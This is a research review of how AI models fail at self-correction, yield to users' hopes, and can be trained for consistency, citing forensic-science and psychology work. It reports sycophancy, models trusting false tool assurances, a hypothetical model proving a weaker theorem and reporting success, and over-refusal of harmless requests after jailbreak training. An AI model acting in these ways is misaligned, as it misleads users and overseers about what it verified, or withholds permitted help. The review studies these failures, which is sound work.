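Self-critique works best when an answer is easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models a logic puzzle called SAT, in which the solver must set variables to true or false so that a formula comes out true. A solution can be very hard to find but is easy to check by substituting the values into the formula. A second attempt removed about 66% of the models' errors on average and made correct answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the puzzles. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, revision made up to 13.25% wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored slightly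 lower after revising.

By this standard, a model should be fairly good at noticing that it has miscalculated the 10% improvement. Judging whether its summary sounds too confident is harder, because the model can't check that by substitution.

### Why long reasoning often repeats the first answer

Reasoning models already review their work without being asked, in passages that often begin with a word such as "Wait". In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) analyzed these passages in eight models on five sets of math problems. They located every point in a chain of thought where the model reached a possible answer, then compared each answer with the next.

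The reasoning after the first answer left that answer unchanged in over 90% of cases. For most models, it changed a wrong answer to a correct one less than 2% of the time. It took up 17 to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Many of the repeated answers were correct, so repeating them was not a mistake, but three rounds of apparent checking should not count as three independent confirmations.

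Reasoning can repeat a wrong first answer instead of correcting it. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found that full reasoning by Qwen3-8B often reproduced the wrong answer that the model had given without reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes cases in which longer reasoning on factual questions added invented details that supported the first guess. If a user's hope influences the first answer, longer reasoning may just add arguments for that answer.

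*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that all the models tested could recover from some errors planted in their reasoning, and that DeepSeek-R1 lost little accuracy. Models seem to miss errors partly because they don't look for them in text they have just written. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the same error when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average rate of such failures at 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding "Wait" after the error reduced the rate by 89.3%.

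### Reviewing in a fresh conversation

If models overlook errors in their own text, they might catch more when the text is presented as someone else's. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review each piece either in the conversation that had produced it or in a new conversation that contained only the piece itself.

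Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. Fresh reviews scored 28.6%, a single review in the original conversation 27.1%, and a second review in the original conversation 21.7%. The first version of the paper reported that a fresh review beat a single review in the original conversation. Song later excluded one run whose records could not be verified, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

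The corrected result supports review in a fresh conversation over repeated review in the original one, but not over a single self-review. Neither kind of review found even 30% of the planted errors. The original conversations didn't involve a user hoping for a particular conclusion, so the study doesn't show how much a fresh conversation helps when the user does.

### False assurances and false alarms

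The clearest evidence for separate verification comes from computer security. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied how language models look for security flaws when given notes from another program. They used 916 pairs of functions, each a vulnerable function and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits.

The notes covered risky operations, such as reading an item from a list at a position that an attacker might control. For each operation, they listed the safety checks that the code performed and any that seemed to be missing. Liu and Gao then falsified some of the notes:

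- A false assurance told the model that a vulnerable function contained the missing check, and cited a line of code that did no such thing.
- A false alarm told the model that a repaired function lacked a check that it actually had.

The model could refute either kind of false note by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations to separate the effect of false information from the effect of having notes at all.

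False assurances lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. The model deepseek-chat's detection rate fell from 75% to 64%. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any configuration, and they raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%. The model apparently looked at the line in question, found the check and judged the function sound.

Accuracy alone can hide this difference, because a model that calls nearly every function vulnerable has little room to react to another alarm. Liu and Gao therefore also measured how far each kind of false note moved the verdict toward its own claim:

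assurance shift = P(safe | false assurance) − P(safe | true notes)

alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarm) − P(vulnerable | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

They defined this measure after seeing results from four configurations, then tested it on seven new models. False assurances moved the new models toward "safe" by an average of 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from "vulnerable" by 0.06. The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.24.

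The written answers suggest why. By a keyword count, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Yet when Liu and Gao gave it the same claims in a separate call and asked it to check each one, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It could usually find the errors in false assurances, but often didn't check for them unless asked.

Some of the gap may also exist because false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. A reviewer can refute a false alarm by finding the check in question, but refuting a false assurance requires establishing that there is no such check. In 57 pairs that had both kinds of false note, deepseek-chat refuted every false alarm in 48 functions but every false assurance in only 36. A reviewer of the checkout analysis similarly has to notice something absent, since the main fault in a congratulatory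 reply is a missing estimate of chance variation.

### Skeptical instructions and separate calls

Liu and Gao tried several ways to make models check assurances. One made a small change to the prompt, relabeling each assurance as a claim "to verify". Another used a separate model call to compare each claim with the code and quote the line that confirmed or contradicted it. The auditing model then received the confirmed claims and a list of the contradicted ones. The table shows the percentage of vulnerable functions that models detected when the notes contained false assurances.

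| Method | Model | Functions | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabel as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | First set | 64 | 82 |
| Relabel as claims to verify | deepseek-chat | New set | 38 | 45 |
| Check in a separate call | deepseek-chat | New test set | 54 | 66 |
| Check in a separate call | qwen-plus | New test set | 78 | 84 |

Relabeling looked like the best instruction on the first set of functions, but its gain on new functions was small enough to be chance. Liu and Gao had chosen it because it did well on the first set, and choosing an instruction this way tends to exaggerate its effect. They therefore chose the separate call on one set of functions and tested it once on another. Its 12-point gain for deepseek-chat was unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), and it did no harm when the notes were true. The 6-point gain for qwen-plus could have been chance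 (p = 0.13).

Telling the auditing model which claims had been refuted also worked better than silently deleting them, raising detection on the development set by 13 points rather than 6. Similarly, an assistant revising its reply to the checkout team might do better with a note that the figures don't support "clear winner" than with a draft that has the phrase removed.

A tool's assurance is only analogous to a welcome conclusion. Both can give a model a reason to stop looking, but nobody in this experiment hoped that the code was safe. The prompt gave the model the role of a security auditor, for whom finding a flaw might count as success. A tool's assurance is also a factual claim from an often reliable source, whereas a user's hope is usually not evidence. The experiment is a good reason to try separate verification on welcome conclusions, but the 12-point gain may not carry over.

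### Why "please double-check" is not neutral

Users and developers often try the simpler approach of asking the model to verify its answer. Awuni, Gyening and Owusu (2026) measured the effect of this request in *AfriSyCo*. They gave seven open models multiple-choice questions in six African languages and kept 1,415 cases, drawn from 100 underlying questions, in which a model first answered correctly.

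A follow-up message in English then named a wrong option, either as a candidate or as the correct answer. Half of the messages also included a request for the model to verify the question independently. The table shows how often the model chose the wrong option.

| How the message presented the wrong option | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| As a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
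| As the correct answer | 74.7% | 67.0% |

A request to verify cut wrong answers by about 27 points when the user's message suggested the option, but by only about 8 when the user sounded more certain and asserted it. Averaged over both kinds of message, the reduction ranged from 11.5 to 27 points across three wordings of the request.

Every message in this comparison named a wrong option, so the comparison doesn't test how a bare "please double-check" affects a correct answer. In a closer test from the same study, the researchers asked the question again three times without naming an option, and models chose the designated wrong answer at least once in 14.5% of cases. A request to double-check may also sound like an objection, and released models often gave in to objections in the experiments by Yao and colleagues.

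If a developer adds such a request only to welcome conclusions, some answers will change because of the request itself. To find out how many, the developer should add the same words to a sample of unwelcome conclusions and compare how often correct answers change.

### Hiding the hope from the reviewer

Blinding is a more direct way to keep the user's hope from influencing a check. A second reader receives the evidence but never learns which conclusion the user wants. Forensic scientists have long faced this problem. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners judged prints they had judged before, this time after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. They changed 17% of their earlier judgments.

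In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror (2025) argues that examiners can't remove such bias by willpower, and trying may make it worse. Laboratories should instead control what each examiner sees. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need the suspect's criminal record, although Dror reports that over 40% of requests include it. The person who collects prints at the crime scene also shouldn't be the one who compares them.

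Examiners need some potentially biasing information, since they can't compare two prints without seeing the suspect's. In these cases, laboratories can use linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that the procedure limits later changes to this description and requires the examiner to document them.

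An assistant could handle the checkout test in much the same way:

1. One call copies out the evidence, including the visitors and purchases for each page, how the team assigned visitors, and which measure it chose in advance. It omits the team's hope and renames the pages A and B, because "new" hints at the result the team wants.
2. A short program confirms that every figure in the original message appears in the copy, in case the first call has dropped an unfavorable one.
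3. A second call, which has no access to the original message or the first reply, judges how strongly the figures favor either page and records its verdict.
4. The same call then receives the factual claims from the first reply, without the congratulations, and marks each one as supported, contradicted or unclear.
5. The system reveals which page is new, along with relevant facts such as the results of past redesigns. The reviewer can change its verdict but must record why.
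6. The assistant writes to the team. It can be as warm as it likes, but it must keep the recorded verdict.

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, tested an early version of the first step. When they added a user's tentative opinion to trivia questions, Llama 2 answered 62.8% correctly. Instructing the model to answer without bias raised this to 71.7%. Having it first rewrite the question without the opinion, then answer the rewritten version, raised accuracy to 80.3%, close to the 82% it scored on questions that never included an opinion. Accuracy was only 74.5% if the model could still see the original question when answering the rewritten one, which supports hiding the original message from the reviewer.

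A drawback of rewriting was that the model no longer benefited when the user's suggestion was correct. Forensic examiners similarly object that context can make their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by William Thompson, whose mathematical model shows that irrelevant context can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads examiners to accept weaker matches.

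Dror also points out that context can lead a court to count evidence twice. If a DNA analyst knows that a witness identified the suspect, the witness may influence both the analyst's report and the jury. Something similar could happen to the mathematician whose computer searches make her hope that her lemma is true. If her hope makes the assistant more confident, and she treats its confidence as independent support, she has counted the searches twice. A blinded verdict avoids this, and she can combine it with the searches herself.

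### How a hope can still reach the reviewer

A new conversation isn't necessarily blind, because many assistants add a stored profile of the user to it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that such context tends to increase agreement, as did *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025). A blinded review should therefore omit both the stored profile and the current conversation.

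Users may also state as fact something they hope is true. Suppose the team writes that the tracking software failed on Tuesday, the new page's worst day. If that is true, the reviewer needs to know it, but the team also has a motive to believe it. *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) tested models that review requests for approval and found that some accepted unverified claims from the user. In one case, a model approved a request because the customer "has now supplied a store receipt", although nobody had confirmed that the receipt existed. In nearly every multi-turn setting, models approved more requests when such a claim followed a denial than when it came with a new request. The paper recommends that a system confirm new evidence before the reviewer sees it. For the checkout test, that would mean checking the server logs for the failure.

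Sometimes the evidence reveals what the user hopes. Anyone who submits their own proof probably hopes it is sound, and removing the sentence that says so won't hide that. The system could instead give the reviewer one step of the proof, along with the results that step relies on, and ask whether the step follows. It could also mix in steps with known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

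Blinding, like rerunning a question without the hope, doesn't help with errors unrelated to the hope. If a model doesn't know that sales usually rise briefly after any redesign, a second call to the same model will probably miss this too. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the author's blind spots, and that a model's own feedback can't supply knowledge it lacks. A different model might have that knowledge, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes.

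### Checks outside the model

An outside check relies on something other than a model's judgment. For the checkout test, a program can calculate the purchase rates and the p-value from the raw data, and it will get the same result whatever the team hopes. For a proof, a formal proof checker can verify that every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules, but someone first has to translate the theorem and the proof into the checker's language.

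Both are much harder to sway than a second reader, but each covers only a narrow question. The table shows what a person or a model would still have to judge.

| What the user hopes | Outside check | What remains to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The new page won | Recalculate the results from the raw data | Whether the team ran a fair test and chose the analysis in advance |
| The proof is sound | Run a formal proof checker | Whether the formal theorem says what the user meant |
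| The lump is harmless | Examination, scan or biopsy | How urgently to arrange it, and what the result means |
| The novel is ready for publishers | None that settles the question | Nearly everything |

The remaining judgments leave room for the same bias. A model that hasn't managed to prove a theorem might formalize a weaker one, prove that, and report success. The checker would correctly accept the proof, but the original theorem would still be unproved. A reader who doesn't know whether the proof succeeded can compare the formalized statement with the original. Similarly, a program can correctly calculate a p-value for an analysis that the model chose because the result looked good. Selective replay addresses this problem.

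A chat assistant can't examine a lump, and more reasoning about a written description can't replace an examination, even if a second reader assesses the description without knowing which answer the patient hopes for. The assistant may help most by recognizing this when it checks its conclusion and telling the patient which examination would settle the question.

Even waiting to see whether a publisher accepts the novel may not be a clear test, since publishers reject good books and accept bad ones. The assistant can still ask for several blinded reviews, presenting the manuscript as a stranger's work and not revealing whether the person asking likes it. If the reviews disagree about whether the ending works, the assistant should tell the author so rather than average them into an encouraging verdict.

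## Training a model to give the same answer whatever the user hopes

A blinded reviewer never learns what the user hopes, but every answer then needs at least one extra call. Consistency training aims for a model that sees the hope and still gives the answer it would have given without it. For the checkout test, a developer could build a training example in four steps:

1. Write a clean prompt that contains the purchase figures and asks what they show.
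2. Write altered prompts by adding one sentence to the clean prompt. In one version the team hopes that the new page won, and in another it hopes that the old page won.
3. Have the model answer the clean prompt.
4. Train the model to give that same reply to the altered prompts.

The developer repeats this for thousands of questions. Nobody has to know the correct answers, because the model supplies its own targets. The training minimizes

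output loss = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where y is the reply to the clean prompt, yₜ is its t-th token, and p is the probability that the model gives this token after reading the altered prompt and the reply so far. A token that the model considers 90% likely adds 0.11 to the loss, and one that it considers 10% likely adds 2.30. If the team's hope makes the model reluctant to write "inconclusive", the loss is high at that word, and training makes the word more likely.

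### The original experiment

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced this method for language models in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They trained GPT-3.5 on about 10,000 prompts that included a user's suggested answer, mixed with an equal number of ordinary instructions. They chose the suggested option at random. It was therefore sometimes correct, so the model couldn't succeed by always rejecting it.

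Before training, the model chose a particular wrong option 23 percentage points more often when the prompt pointed to it. Training cut this difference to 3 points, even though the test used new kinds of question. Some of the improvement came from extra training of any kind, since the difference also fell, to 16 points, in a control model trained only on its own replies and prompts that didn't point to an answer.

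The training also reduced the average effect of eight influences that it had not included, from 43 points to 27, compared with 38 for the control. The improvement was uneven. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the rate at which the model abandoned a correct answer fell from 50% to 17%. When the prompt contained an argument for the wrong option, the effect fell only from 67 points to 59.

Chua and colleagues also read some of the reasoning by hand. On one set of questions, the share of replies containing a coherent argument for the wrong answer that the prompt favored fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after. This result is valuable because a reader who doesn't know the correct answer has little chance of catching such an argument.

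### Matching activations instead of words

A developer can also train on the model's internal activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, developed this version and compared it with training on outputs. Its loss is

activation loss = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(altered prompt) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

where h is the list of activations at one layer and token in the model being trained, and h₀ is the corresponding list in the original model. The loss is zero when the added sentence leaves no trace in the activations that it covers.

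The comparison covers only the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. It therefore includes all the figures if the team states its hope before giving them, but almost nothing if the hope comes last.

Before training, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into a small model, Gemma 2 2B, while it processed the altered one. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer on 86% of questions, compared with 49% without the copying. Copying activations at a single layer achieved only 65%, so they trained on all layers.

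### Results on five models

In a typical altered prompt from this study, the user writes "I like answer A, but what do you think?" This comes closer to expressing a hope than most cues in the research. The table shows, in percentages, how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer and how accurate it was on the same test, MMLU, without a suggestion.

| Model | Avoided, before | Avoided, output training | Avoided, activation training | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, output training | Accuracy, activation training |
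|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 76.9 | 78.7 | 77.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 81.4 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 87.8 |

Both methods made the four Gemma models less sycophantic by roughly 10 to 15 points, usually without lowering accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model, output training reduced sycophancy by only three points. Activation training reduced it by less than one point, which could be chance, and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Gemini had less sycophancy to remove. No method could reach 100%, because even an unbiased model sometimes picks the suggested option by mistake.

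The targets have to come from the model being trained. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on replies that Chua's team had collected from GPT-3.5, Gemini's accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it avoided the user's wrong answer less often than before (81.4%). Gemini had apparently learned to answer more like the weaker model. Irpan's team calls such targets stale. Stale targets can also reflect rules for the assistant's behavior that the developer has since changed, whereas fresh ones follow the current rules automatically.

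### Learning from the model's own replies

In output training, the model studies finished replies in which the user's suggestion played no part. It never practices on a reply of its own that has begun to drift toward the user's answer. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, changed this. They make two copies of a model, a student that learns and a teacher that stays fixed. The student reads the altered prompt and writes its own reply. The teacher reads the clean prompt and scores every token that the student wrote:

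penaltyₜ = log p(yₜ | altered prompt, student) − log p(yₜ | clean prompt, teacher)

Suppose the user has written that the answer is C, and the student gives C a probability of 80% while the teacher gives it 20%. The penalty is log 4, or about 1.39, and training makes the student less likely to write C at that point. When the two probabilities are equal, the penalty is zero. The student then writes new replies, so the next corrections apply to its current mistakes.

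The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on 6,000 altered questions, in which the user's answer was always wrong.

| Measure | Before | Output training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the user's wrong answer | 16.5% | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| Increase caused by the suggestion, in points | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Same answer with and without the suggestion | 84.3% | 84.6% | 89.5% |

On-policy training removed about three-quarters of the suggestion's effect, while output training, the older method, removed about a third. After output training, the model chose the user's answer less often but was hardly more likely to repeat the answer it gave without the suggestion (last row).

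In one question about which factor raises the risk of lung cancer, the user cited an expert who supposedly said saturated fat. After output training, Qwen3-8B recalled the study linking high-dose beta-carotene supplements to higher risk, but still answered saturated fat because the user had cited an expert. After on-policy training, it cited the same study and answered correctly.

Some of on-policy training's advantage may come from more training. The on-policy student wrote four replies to each altered prompt, while output training used one teacher reply for all the altered versions of a question. On-policy training also took about 48 hours for three models, compared with about 2.5 for output training.

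On-policy training also did less damage to other abilities. Output training against sycophancy lowered another model's scores on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions by 15 to 35 points, while on-policy training kept that model, gpt-oss-20b, within about seven points of its original scores. But the degradation was not always "minimal", the word used in the paper's title. When Han and colleagues used on-policy training to make Qwen3-8B resist jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request so that the model won't refuse it), its mathematics score fell from 80.8% to 59.2%.

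### Adjusting the model while it answers

Kim and Torr (2025), in *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, try to reduce the influence of a slanted question without retraining the model. They start with a few pairs of prompts that differ only in slant. For example, one prompt might ask what evidence supports the claim that the flavor enhancer MSG is harmful, and the other what evidence challenges it. They then average the difference between the model's activations on the two sides to get a direction in activation space.

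For each new question, the method adds this direction to the activations at seven strengths, from −3 to 3. This produces seven variants of the same model, including one with no change. It then mixes their predictions for each next word:

p(next word) = Σ wₐ × pₐ(next word)

pₐ is the prediction at strength a, and the weight wₐ depends on how closely the activations for the question align with the direction. Kim and Torr use a mixture because no single strength works for every question.

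Three small models were tested on neutral questions and on versions slanted each way. On TruthfulQA, a set of open-ended questions that invite common misconceptions, the share that Mistral 7B answered correctly under all three wordings rose from 29.9% to 59.1%. But on MMLU, the same measure fell from 59.0% to 49.9% for Llama 3.1 8B.

Accuracy also rose on the neutral questions, with Mistral going from 64.2% to 74.2% on TruthfulQA. Removing the effect of a slant can't explain all of that gain. The weights are also puzzling. Kim and Torr describe them as favoring the variants whose slant matches the question's, which should strengthen the slant rather than offset it.

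The slanted questions don't express hopes, and some are reasonable requests for one side of the evidence. MoLaCE could still suit a developer who can't retrain a model, but it requires access to the model's activations, so customers of commercial assistants can't apply it themselves.

### Advantages over selective checking

A system that checks welcome conclusions more carefully has to identify what the user hopes, and it may get this wrong or treat some groups of users worse than others. A model trained for consistency doesn't have to identify the user's hopes when it answers, because the developer chooses the added sentences during training and the model learns to respond to all of them the same way. This approach also fits the principle of equal treatment in OpenAI's Model Spec.

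Consistency training also doesn't teach the model to be pessimistic. A model trained to doubt welcome conclusions could learn that hopeful users are usually wrong, but consistency training teaches it to give the same reply it would give if the user had expressed no hope. If each checkout page had 50,000 visitors and that reply was that the new page won, the model would learn to tell the hopeful team the same thing.

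Training away most of a model's lean could greatly reduce the number of checks a developer needs. In the earlier example of 1,000 hoped-for claims, removing the whole lean left 85 errors with no checks, compared with 71.5 after checking all 565 of the leaning model's "yes" answers. No published method removes the whole lean, but a developer could remove most of it.

### When the user's suggestion is right

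Most of these studies test only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignores users altogether would score very well. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, also included correct suggestions. They trained two small models with four methods. The first two were output training and activation training. The third matched the model's attention patterns, which control how much each token draws on the others. The fourth used reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often as it would without the suggestion.

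Gupta and colleagues looked at questions that a model got wrong without help. Before training, the model adopted a suggested answer on more than half of them, whether the suggestion was right or wrong. All four training methods reduced both rates by similar amounts. The reduction for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the reduction for wrong ones. They then tried output training with targets that depended on whether the suggestion was correct, but this mostly weakened the training without making the model more selective.

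Ignoring what the user says is a serious fault if the user is offering knowledge, but less serious if the user is expressing a hope, which is usually weak evidence. But real messages mix hopes with facts. A mathematician might write that she hopes her lemma is true and that it has held in every case her computer has tried. Both prompts in a training pair should contain the computer results, so that the model learns to ignore only the hope. The developer could add other pairs in which the results differ and the answer should change.

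Even then, the model might become less responsive to evidence in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compared how often models adopted an answer from the user and from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the reliable source's answer 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Instructions and activation changes meant to reduce sycophancy lowered both rates. The paper doesn't report on consistency training, but the results from Gupta and colleagues suggest a similar trade-off.

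They also found that the effect depends on where the suggestion appears. They put every training suggestion before the question. On Llama 3.1 8B, activation training removed 82% of the suggestion's harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. Users often finish a message by saying what they hope, so training examples should put the hope in different places, as Chua and colleagues did with their suggestions.

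### Errors in the clean answer

Consistency training can only teach a model to repeat answers it already gives, including the wrong ones. In an earlier example, a model declared the new checkout page the winner in 35 of 100 runs when the team stated no hope, although the figures didn't support declaring a winner. If training worked perfectly, the model would still make this mistake in 35 of 100 runs, whatever the team hoped.

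Consistency training can also make a sycophantic model worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) trained open models to confirm users' answers to arithmetic problems, to make them sycophantic, and then applied consistency training. Sycophancy rose by an average of 18.8 points with activation training and 10.0 points with output training, although the results for output training varied so much between runs that the increase could be due to chance.

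Africa and Mani attribute this to sycophantic behavior already present in these models' clean replies. That can't fully explain it, because the clean prompt in their published example contains no user's answer to agree with. The danger also seems smaller for ordinary assistants. Across Llama models that had normal post-training before the researchers made them sycophantic, consistency training had almost no net effect (−0.2 points), while base models showed an increase of 19.8 points.

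A developer can reduce the problem by discarding bad targets. In work on jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the prompts where the clean reply was already safe. For the checkout test, a separate check could reject any clean reply that doesn't mention chance variation. But this makes the method less simple, since someone has to decide what counts as a good reply.

### From multiple choice to advice

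The sycophancy results for consistency training come from questions where the user names an answer, usually one of a few options, and the training prompts are mostly explicit, such as "I think it's B". *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, also counts a shift toward a user's implicit preferences as sycophancy, but these cases are much harder, as when a frightened patient never says what they hope.

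In the jailbreak experiments, the method did change free-form replies. On one set of harmful requests, output training cut the share of jailbreaks that worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. It also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one set of these, the share it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would help. A model trained to disregard users' hopes might overreact similarly, for example by ignoring a patient's request not to hear survival figures.

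Good results on factual questions may not carry over to advice or feedback. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared several assistant personas and found that how readily a persona changed its factual answers under pressure did not necessarily predict how positively it judged users' own work. The study didn't involve consistency training, but it is a reason to test factual answers separately from advice and feedback. A developer could give a trained model the same short story from a hopeful author and from a stranger, and compare the faults it mentions.

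Output training creates another problem for advice because it treats every word alike. A patient frightened about a lump should get the same estimate and advice as anyone else, but in a gentler tone. Training the model to repeat, word for word, the reply it gives to a plain description of the lump would penalize that tone. The reinforcement learning method that Gupta and colleagues tested could avoid this, since it compares only how often the model reaches a given answer. To use it for advice, a developer would need a second model to extract the estimate and the recommendation from each reply.

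### Equal answers without equal checking

A model can give the same answer to two users who hope for opposite results and still check the evidence less carefully for one of them. An experimenter could detect this by planting an error in the figures and comparing how often the model catches it in each case, but none of these training studies reports such a test.

Some versions of this training are more likely than others to make the model check equally carefully whatever the user hopes. Chua and colleagues included the chain of thought in half of their targets, so the model practiced repeating both the steps and the answer. Han and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on its reasoning. Irpan and colleagues tested Gemini with its reasoning turned off. A method that compares only final answers doesn't directly train the model to check both versions of a prompt equally.

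A model can also check every team's conclusion equally and still check too little. If the clean reply to the checkout team doesn't address whether chance could explain the difference, the model learns to omit this check for every team, whatever the team hopes.

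## Training the habit of looking for contrary evidence

Besides training a model to give every user the same answer, a developer can teach it to look for evidence against whatever it is about to conclude. Psychologists have tried to teach people this habit since the 1980s.

### Asking people to consider the opposite

*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for reducing bias. It built on an earlier experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read evidence about whether it deters murder. Both sides came away more convinced of what they already believed.

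Stafford's *How to overcome bias* describes an experiment in which researchers told some people to be "as objective and unbiased as possible", like a judge or juror. They gave others a procedure, which was to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

People who tried to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment. People who considered the opposite didn't rate the studies they agreed with more highly than the others, and their views didn't become more extreme. Considering the opposite also worked better in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality. The strategy worked even without an explicit instruction, when the materials made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

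This fits Kunda's point that wanting to be accurate isn't enough without a better method. For the checkout test, the method would be to ask whether the same analysis would seem good enough if it had favored the old page.

### Whether the effect lasts

In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) reviewed research on whether training against bias has lasting effects. They found only 12 studies that retested people at least two weeks after training. Most of these studies used games or videos, and the games usually still reduced bias at the later test, in some cases after 8 or 12 weeks. But only one study measured behavior in a realistic setting outside the training, and they concluded that there was too little evidence that such training improves real decisions.

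Results are mixed on whether training transfers to new tasks. Sellier (2019) measured bias through participants' solutions to a case, without telling them that bias was being measured. Trained participants were 29% less likely to choose an inferior solution that confirmed a hypothesis. Van Brussel, Timmermans and colleagues (2020), in *‘Consider the Opposite’*, compared ways of teaching the 1984 strategy and found no differences between them on new kinds of task.

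*Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomized trials with 10,941 participants. The average benefit was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put a typical trained student ahead of about 60% of untrained ones. The reviewers rated every trial as having a high or unclear risk of bias.

A semester of practice may do more. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared a critical thinking class with other philosophy classes. Students in the critical thinking class first agreed to a simple rule in an easy case, such as not inferring a cause from a correlation alone. They then practiced applying it to harder cases for the rest of the semester. For four of the five biases, the benefit exceeded 0.8 standard deviations and lasted at least 16 months.

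All five rules in that class forbid a kind of conclusion, so a student who doubted everything would also have scored well. Bishop and colleagues couldn't rule this out in an earlier study, so they added checks for general skepticism to this one. Anyone who trains a model to look for contrary evidence has the same problem of distinguishing that habit from general skepticism.

### A similar contrast in language models

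Bhalla and Gligorić compared two prompts that resemble the 1984 instructions. They asked six models yes/no questions about contested topics and added a sentence such as "It is probably not the case." One prompt told the model not to be sycophantic or let the user's premise influence its answer. The other included a similar warning but also took the model through five steps:

1. Identify what the user's premise suggests.
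2. Consider the answer under the opposite premise.
3. Reason from general knowledge.
4. Answer as if the user had assumed nothing.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

The plain warning only partly helped the models that responded best to it, and it made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. With the five steps, Llama's score fell to 0.06 when the user sounded certain. A score of 0 means the user's leaning has no effect.

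Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to disagree with users who sounded certain, and the five steps didn't correct this. It scored −0.37, meaning it said "yes" less than half as often to users certain of a yes as to users certain of a no.

The comparison favors the five steps for another reason. The plain warning came with an order to answer in one word, whereas the five steps came with ten worked examples and room to reason. Some of the improvement may come from those advantages and not from considering the opposite. The researchers also checked whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence when it used the steps. It did, but they didn't report this test for the other models.

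### A game that rewards contrary tests

Looking for evidence differs from imagining the opposite answer. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) used the 2-4-6 puzzle to study how models search for evidence. The model proposes the number sequences, as people did in Peter Wason's original 1960 study, whereas in Batista and Griffiths's version a chatbot supplied them.

Wason told 29 people that 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which was any three increasing numbers. To work out the rule, they proposed other triples, and he told them whether each one fitted. The six people whose first announced rule was correct proposed 1.79 triples that broke their current guess for every triple that fitted it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

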